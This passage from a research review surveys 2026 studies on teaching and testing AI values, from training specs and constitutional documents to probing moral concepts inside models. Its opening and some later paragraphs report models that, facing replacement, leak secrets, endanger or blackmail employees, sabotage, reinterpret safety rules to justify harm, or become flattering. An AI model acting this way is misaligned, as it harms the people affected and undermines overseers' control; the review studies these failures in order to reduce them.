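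Li and colleagues then applied the method to an email agent that discovers it may be replaced and has a chance to leak company secrets or endanger an employee. Their spec explained why fear of termination can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that the end justifies the means, and it drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The training examples were only short conversations. Training on both the documents and the examples reduced misconduct from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training on examples with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, reduced it to 48% and 14%, respectively.

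More examples could at least partly make up for the missing documents. Trained on 80,000 examples, Qwen3-32B came close to zero misconduct with or without the documents, provided the examples included reasoning. On this test, the documents reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of 10 to 60, depending on the model and the kind of example. Only a harder test could show that the documents taught something examples can't.

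Li and colleagues also compared explaining rules with adding detail. They wrote three specs around the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and the third added detailed subrules until it was as long as the one with explanations. Both additions reduced misconduct. The researchers also looked for "policy misuse", where a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful act.

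| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and explanations | 2% | 0% |

This is some of the best evidence that reasons help a model apply a rule as its writers meant it, because all three specs had the same amount of training text. But the advantage of reasons over subrules is large in only one of the two models.

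### Documents without examples, and examples without documents

OpenAI got a much weaker result from a related method. Its *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes training a model similar to the company's o4-mini on 230,000 documents about fictional AI systems that behave well, including their reasons for not behaving badly. A second copy trained on documents about systems that behave badly, and a third skipped this stage. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

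On multiple-choice questions like those the documents were based on, the copies scored in the expected order. In more realistic chats, the first two copies usually scored about the same, and neither scored below the third. On one benchmark, the copy trained on documents about bad behaviour did better than the one trained on documents about good behaviour. On tasks where the models acted as agents, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. The documents may have made the subject of AI misconduct more prominent without teaching the models to behave well or badly.

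The missing examples can explain only part of the contrast with Li and colleagues, who also found that documents alone did far less than documents and examples together. Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% with documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI systems, followed only by a generic set of chats. Their documents discussed the principles themselves and OpenAI's did not, which may be the important difference. But the models and the later training also differed, and nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time.

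Examples can also generalise without any such documents. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, 2026) added a small amount of training on traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction to a model's ordinary reinforcement learning. The model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks than one given the same amount of training without the traits. Training on health conversations alone reduced deception and cheating elsewhere, the reverse of emergent misalignment. Training with no health or science conversations still improved answers about health.

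These results count against the view that a model must be given reasons. They don't show that explanations add nothing, because the study didn't test a version that included them, and one of the rewarded traits was explaining one's own thinking. Variety in the training examples may matter as much as reasons. The examples that helped least in *Teaching Claude Why* all had a similar structure, while Jagadeesh and colleagues covered medicine, law, engineering and business.

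### Reciting a principle and applying it

Training on stated principles can teach a model to recite them without teaching it to apply them. A model can recite a principle just by connecting a question about its values with a familiar text. To apply the principle, it has to recognise that a new case falls under it, often when nothing in the case mentions the principle.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team (2026) trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents describing a list of good traits. Early versions became better at naming the traits when asked for important values, but didn't reliably show them in conversation. Later versions did better, and adding example conversations improved results on all four of the team's safety tests, which the team chose to be unlike the training data.

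To teach the model to ask for clarification when a request is unclear, the team trained it on conversations in which it did so. The model then asked for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?". Every example was reasonable, but the data contained too few cases in which asking was wrong. If all the examples have the form "if X, then Y", a learner can fit them just as well with "always Y". The team suspects that a traits document works better if it also explains when not to follow a trait and how to weigh traits against each other, though it didn't test this separately.

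Recall and behaviour were more closely linked in Anthropic's work. Among models trained on different sets of constitutional documents, those with better recall of the constitution also gave better answers to open questions and blackmailed less. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the models had "somewhat" internalised the content. The correlation could partly reflect the amount of training text, which differed between the models and could have improved both recall and behaviour.

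Two of their other findings suggest that the models relied partly on surface cues. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI system had a name other than Claude. The name doesn't affect whether sabotage is wrong, so part of the model's good conduct depended on a cue that usually accompanied its safety training. Models trained on the constitution also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. They had learned facts about a character called Claude without fully adopting them as their own, and Kutasov and colleagues still found this difference in Claude Opus 4.5.

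### Rewarding good moral arguments

If reasons matter, rewarding a model for arguing well might also improve its moral judgment. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested this in *Consistency Is Not Validity* with a small version of Google's Gemma 4. They used a language model to extract dilemmas from four classic novels and kept the 156 in which a logic program confirmed that nobody could satisfy both duties at once. Gemma had to argue each dilemma from five ethical theories, including Kant's and utilitarianism.

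For each combination, the model wrote eight arguments and then judged a tournament between them. It compared all 28 pairs twice, with the order reversed the second time. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Arguments that won more often earned a higher reward, with an adjustment for length. On a separate set of human-written arguments, the model chose the one people preferred in 78.5% of the pairs where its verdict didn't depend on the order.

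The researchers then tested the model on dilemmas, advice posts and fables that were not part of its training.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Indirect, hedged advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable, out of five | 56.5% | 53.4% |

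The model had become more decisive and more consistent, but not better at judging. The third test is especially informative because it presents a conflict from both sides, and a model that agrees with each narrator in turn has no stable judgment of who was wrong. A model that has a principle should give the same answer whichever option comes first, because the order doesn't affect which one is right. But a model can do this and still accept whatever premise the user supplies.

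Practice in arguing from stated principles mostly taught the model to sound sure of them. After training, its arguments used "must" and "should" far more often and "because" less often. The change was much the same whichever ethical theory the model was defending, and when it argued as a Kantian, it used fewer Kantian terms than before.

The researchers trained one small model once in each of three versions. They didn't compare its self-judging with an independent judge or check its arguments by hand. The fable test also assumes that each fable has one correct moral. Rewarding arguments could therefore still work with a better judge, but the experiment shows that greater consistency is poor evidence of better judgment.

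### From choices back to principles

Inverse constitutional AI reverses the process and tries to infer a written constitution from existing preference data. A language model reads pairs of answers and proposes principles that could explain why raters preferred one over the other. The method then merges similar proposals, checks how many of the raters' choices each one reproduces, and keeps the best. Finally, a language model uses this short list to try to predict the raters' choices.

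A list of principles that predicts raters' choices well is compact and readable, but much of its accuracy may come from the language model that applies it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a language model agrees with the raters on 70% of pairs without the list and on 74% with it. The list then adds only four percentage points, and the rest comes from what the model already knew about people's preferences. A principle such as "choose the more helpful answer" could reproduce many choices while leaving the model to decide what is helpful.

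Even a list of principles that adds a great deal may only summarise the choices. If we ran the cheese experiment in reverse, a language model could explain the preferences by affordability or by American origin. Both explanations would predict new choices between the same kinds of cheese equally well. A language model might also give a respectable reason, such as thoroughness, when raters had simply preferred longer answers.

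De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that an explanation of a judge's preferences may not hold for new material. On human-written arguments, their judge's overall preference matched its verdict on rhetoric most often. On the model's own arguments, it matched the verdict on rhetoric least often and the verdict on dialectic (roughly, how well an argument deals with opposing views) most often. A constitution extracted from the first set could therefore have overemphasized rhetoric for the second.

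A summary can still be useful, because a developer who reads that raters favour flattery can correct the data before training. Using the extracted text as a spec is riskier, because the cheese experiment suggests that a model trained on it would apply the stated reason to new subjects, whether or not it was the raters' reason.

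## How can a value model be tested for principles?

Researchers could test value models much as they tested networks trained on orbits and board games, but they would first have to write down a principle to look for. Vafa and colleagues describe this as a limitation of their method, which can check a proposed world model but can't discover one.

One deliberately crude principle is that only consent and harm matter when one person uses another's property. Every such case then falls into one of four states, depending on whether the owner consented and whether the use caused harm.

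| | No harm | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Ana rides a neighbour's bicycle with permission and returns it intact | Ana rides it with permission and returns it broken |
| No consent | Ana rides it without permission and returns it intact | Ana rides it without permission and returns it broken |

A value model could judge most everyday cases of this kind correctly just by reacting to words like "stole" and "broken". Four tests could help show whether it had learned more than that.

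| Test | What researchers would do | What success would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out extremes | Fit the model to small losses and test it on large ones | Its scores extend beyond the training range | Whether people judge the extremes reliably |
| Matched cases | Change only consent, only harm or only an irrelevant detail | What the score responds to in those cases | Whether it responds the same way elsewhere |
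| Reading frozen activity | Look for consent and harm inside the unaltered network | The information is there | Whether the score depends on it |
| Adaptation | Teach copies of the model new tasks that depend only on consent and harm | Which cases the model treats as alike when it learns | Whether it also treats them alike in ordinary scoring |

Nobody appears to have held out extreme moral cases the way Cranmer and colleagues held out the densest halos of dark matter. A developer could fit a model to judgments about bicycles and phones, then test it on judgments about houses and life savings. Such cases are outside the training range but within most people's experience, so human judgments about them should be more reliable than intuitions about runaway trolleys. Researchers have tried versions of the other three tests on moral concepts in language models, though less often on reward models.

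### Adapting a model to consent and harm

The inductive bias probe has apparently not been used on a moral principle, so the following experiment and its numbers are invented. Researchers write eight descriptions, two for each of the four states. They toss a coin to label each state 0 or 1, train a fresh copy of the value model on other descriptions of the same states with those labels, and have it label the eight. The labels have no moral meaning, so in one run the best and worst states might both be labeled 1.

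Each run gives 4 comparisons between two wordings of the same state and 24 between descriptions of different states. Over ten runs with new coin tosses, that makes 40 and 240. Suppose the copies label the two wordings alike in 34 of the 40 comparisons, and label different states alike in 132 of the 240:

respecting state = 34/40 = 0.85

distinguishing state = 1 − 132/240 = 0.45

A perfect model would score 1 for respecting state but, as in the raw Othello scores, only about 0.5 for distinguishing state, because coin tosses give two different states the same label half the time. Over ten runs, chance typically moves a perfect model's second score by about 0.06 in either direction. The researchers can calculate the exact score because they know how the coins fell. If different states shared a label in 33 of 60 cases, a perfect model would have scored 0.45. Running each of the 16 possible labellings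 once would make that score exactly 0.5.

The 0.45 is therefore not evidence that the model confuses the states. Guessing could also produce it, but would be unlikely to produce the 0.85 as well. The two scores show that the copies mostly sorted cases by consent and harm, but that something else about the wording affected six of the comparisons. If all six involved the same two descriptions, one with "took without asking" and the other with "stole", the model probably reacted to that difference in wording. If the six involved various descriptions, the copies may have had too few examples.

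Even a model that only matches words could get a perfect result. Vafa and colleagues had a similar problem with Othello, because two games that reached the same board nearly always consisted of the same moves in a different order. A network that compared only which moves were played, ignoring their order, would have scored well, so they used games that all contained the same moves. A test of consent could similarly use descriptions that all say the neighbour agreed to lend one thing and refused to lend another. Whether Ana had permission would then depend on which of the two she took.

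A capable language model can also learn to sort texts by almost anything, so researchers should repeat the experiment with states that don't matter morally, such as the weather and the day of the week. If the model did just as well, the original result would show that it can learn to pick up consent and harm, but not that it is inclined to. To test whether it is inclined to, researchers need examples that fit both a moral feature and a rival one, followed by cases where the two features give different answers.

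*Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) tests whether models generalize deep values or shallow preferences. For example, a person might always choose answers that are both honest and informal, and the model must then predict whether they would prefer an honest formal answer or a dishonest informal one. All the models tested, whatever their size or developer, tended to follow the shallow preference. *Deep Value Benchmark* acknowledges that this is not always unreasonable, since the examples don't show which feature the person cares about. The result is therefore good evidence about these models' inductive bias, but weaker evidence that they misunderstood the person's values.

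### What spreads after training on one value?

Researchers can also train a model on one value and see what else changes. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 15 values, one at a time. They selected pairs of answers in which only one expressed the value, and rewarded that answer even if the original raters had rejected it. The models also began to express related values, and sometimes contrasting ones. Training on any of the values, including honesty, made them more flattering.

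This might mean that the models represent values as connected. It might also result from the training, which rewarded both honesty and empathy when an answer expressed both. The labels were also imprecise. Human annotators found the intended value in 77% of the selected answers on average, but in only 38% of those chosen for empathy.

*MoralReason* (2025) trained a model on one ethical theory and tested it on unfamiliar dilemmas, with prompts that mentioned no theory. Training on utilitarianism raised the model's utilitarian score from 0.207 to 0.964. Training on deontology, the ethics of duties, raised its deontological score from 0.207 to 0.657, while training on virtue ethics, which the model already favoured, had little effect. The results show that a model can learn to apply a theory to new cases, but they are weaker evidence of what it had learned before this training.

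### Looking for moral concepts inside language models

Fine-tuning may damage what a network already represents, as Internò and colleagues argued about orbits, so it makes sense to probe the unaltered network too. But *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that a probe can score well by memorising words. Researchers check for this by giving words random labels and seeing whether the probe learns those equally well.

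Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, fitted linear probes to six models using a benchmark with separate sections for five approaches to ethics. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the probes reached 95% accuracy on virtue and 84% on utilitarianism. When the researchers rephrased the scenarios without changing their meaning, the probes' new predictions correlated only weakly with the original ones. The researchers also shifted the network's activity in the directions the probes had found. This changed whether the network favoured option A or option B, but didn't make its ethical answers more accurate. The probes had apparently learned the benchmark's templates as well as its ethical content.

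In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) fitted a direction for each of the six moral concerns in Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory (care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity). The directions were distinct but had an average similarity of 0.26, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average for comparable non-moral concepts was 0.013. The moral categories therefore share something, though it could be emotional tone.

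The theory also predicts that care, fairness and liberty form one group and the other three categories form another. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of this, but the test could hardly have provided strong evidence for it. Six categories can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in ten.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence that such directions affect a model's answers. They found directions for five of the categories in 14 models and confirmed them on human-labelled Reddit posts. Adding a direction to a model's activity shifted its moral answers in the expected way. This shows that the direction can influence the answers, but not that the model normally relies on it. To show that it does, researchers have to remove or replace something the model already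 computes.

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) tested 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The researchers wrote pairs of phrases that differ by a few words, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, and five annotators checked them. Some pairs involved morality, while others involved prudence, manners, taste or evidence. The researchers copied the output of one attention head (a component that brings in information from earlier words) from the model's run on one phrase into its run on the other, then measured how much the model's verdict changed.

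In each model, they had picked out ten heads that strongly affected moral verdicts. These heads mattered about as much for the other norms. Removing them reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios on an independent ethics benchmark by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads. So the networks do use these heads, but for evaluation in general, not just moral evaluation. Most of the internal features that had looked moral were responding to the word "morally" in the prompt.

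The models could still tell the norms apart, and when asked which norm a pair involved, they chose the annotators' category 81% to 92% of the time. The category was easy to read from the network but contributed little to moral verdicts. Removing its direction weakened the verdicts by only 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models tested this way.

None of this rules out principles, because a general evaluation mechanism could receive its input from a part of the network that applies a principle. Nobody appears to have looked for consent in the same way, but researchers could remove whatever represents it and compare scores again. Cases that differ only in consent should then score alike, while cases that differ only in harm should still score differently.

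### Changing one feature at a time

Matched cases test the score itself. Reward models and language models can fail such tests when only the wording changes. However, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) report better results for eight 2026 models in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They added emotional stories, irrelevant details or unrelated chat histories to 1,000 short moral cases. The emotional stories came from *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), which had reached a more pessimistic conclusion.

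The models listed the morally relevant features of each case, and another network measured how similar the lists were with and without the additions. Average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86, while lists for unrelated cases averaged about 0.61. A much smaller model often scored close to 0.61, so the measure can detect failure.

An average similarity score may miss the failures that matter most. Suppose a model lists ten features, each with a similarity of 0.86, and one of them is that the patient refused treatment. If an added story makes the model leave out the refusal and that feature's similarity drops to 0.60, the average only falls to 0.83. Kilov and colleagues also point out that a model that gave the same generic list for every case would look perfectly stable.

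Stable verdicts can be easy to obtain. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that their model's verdict changed with the order of the options 14.3% of the time, but only 4.3% of the time when the prompt included four arbitrary example answers. The model still sided with whoever told the story about as often as before. Carefully chosen examples reduced that tendency too, from 45.3% to 26.8%.

A matched test should include changes that ought to alter the verdict, and someone has to decide which changes those are. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) varies features known to shift human judgments, such as how closely people are related and how directly someone acts. If a model's verdicts don't depend on how directly someone acts, it fails as a predictor of human judgments, but it may be following a better principle than people do.

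### When a test fails

A failed test of consent and harm would be harder to interpret than one on the simulated orbits, because the true states aren't known. Suppose the copies keep treating two descriptions differently even though, in both, the owner agreed and the bicycle came back broken. In one of them, the owner is a child. The model may be reacting to an irrelevant detail, the principle may be wrong because it leaves out whether someone is able to give consent, or people may disagree about whether a child's permission counts.

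Researchers could ask 100 people whether the two cases differ morally. If 95 say no, the model is probably wrong. If 95 say yes, the principle needs another feature. If they split evenly, they may be guessing, so the researchers should ask again a few weeks later. If nearly everyone repeats their earlier answer, the disagreement is real and the test has no single right answer.

The test may also be faulty, as Ghazaryan and Dönmez found with the question about pleasant situations. On everyday moral cases, a clearer prompt raised one reward model's accuracy from 39.4% to 99.6%.

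Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar write in *Beyond Verdicts* that most evaluations of moral competence check whether models match human judgments. That works best where people agree. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* found that language models matched human judgments in such cases but didn't capture the range of views where people disagreed. The models also drew on fewer values than people did. A reward model that gives each answer a single score can't represent such disagreement. If half the raters strongly prefer one answer and half strongly prefer the other, the two answers get equal scores, as they would if no rater had a preference.

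Collecting new human judgments is also becoming less reliable. Kilov and colleagues cite estimates that between 30% and 90% of responses to online surveys may be fraudulent or otherwise inauthentic, and evidence that 3% to 7% is enough to distort results. A language model can't simply replace the human judges, because its own moral judgment would need testing first.

### Reflection, coherence and expert panels

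Researchers could replace quick verdicts with the reflective judgments that Steinhardt and Evans suggested. Someone who accepts that only consent and harm matter might change their mind on hearing that Ana took the bicycle without asking because she had to fetch a doctor. The principle would then need to account for emergencies. Researchers could check that the discussion isn't creating the opinion by presenting the arguments in different orders to different people and seeing whether they reach the same conclusion.

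Asking people to reflect on a principle tests whether they accept it, not whether it produced their earlier judgments. A person may sincerely endorse impartiality and still favour their friends. Developers have to decide whether a value model should predict the judgments people actually make or those they would make on reflection, because a model that succeeds at one may fail at the other.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a related proposal to evaluate a model by whether its justifications survive critical scrutiny. But a model may reproduce the form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments behind it, which Haas and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) call the facsimile problem. Good justifications are therefore more informative when researchers also check that the model's verdicts change if the facts it cites change.

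Coherence can substitute for ground truth and is easier to check. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) had language models label moral cases consistently, without any human verdicts. This more than halved the models' errors involving social bias. But labels with every verdict reversed can be just as consistent, so the method still depends on what the model learned about right and wrong from human text.

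Expert panels can assess a model's reasons as well as its verdicts. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee et al., 2025) uses experts' scoring criteria to evaluate how a model reasons. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy et al., 2025) tests whether a model can identify and weigh the relevant features of a case and recognise when it needs more information. Philosophers have thought about more cases than most people, but their training may commit them to a theory, and averaging a panel's judgments could hide a dispute between theories.

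Panels may be more useful for choosing which features to test than for giving the right verdicts. Utilitarians and Kantians might disagree about whether Ana may take the bicycle to fetch a doctor, but they could still agree that the emergency matters, that a child's permission counts for less than an adult's, and that the colour of the bicycle is irrelevant.
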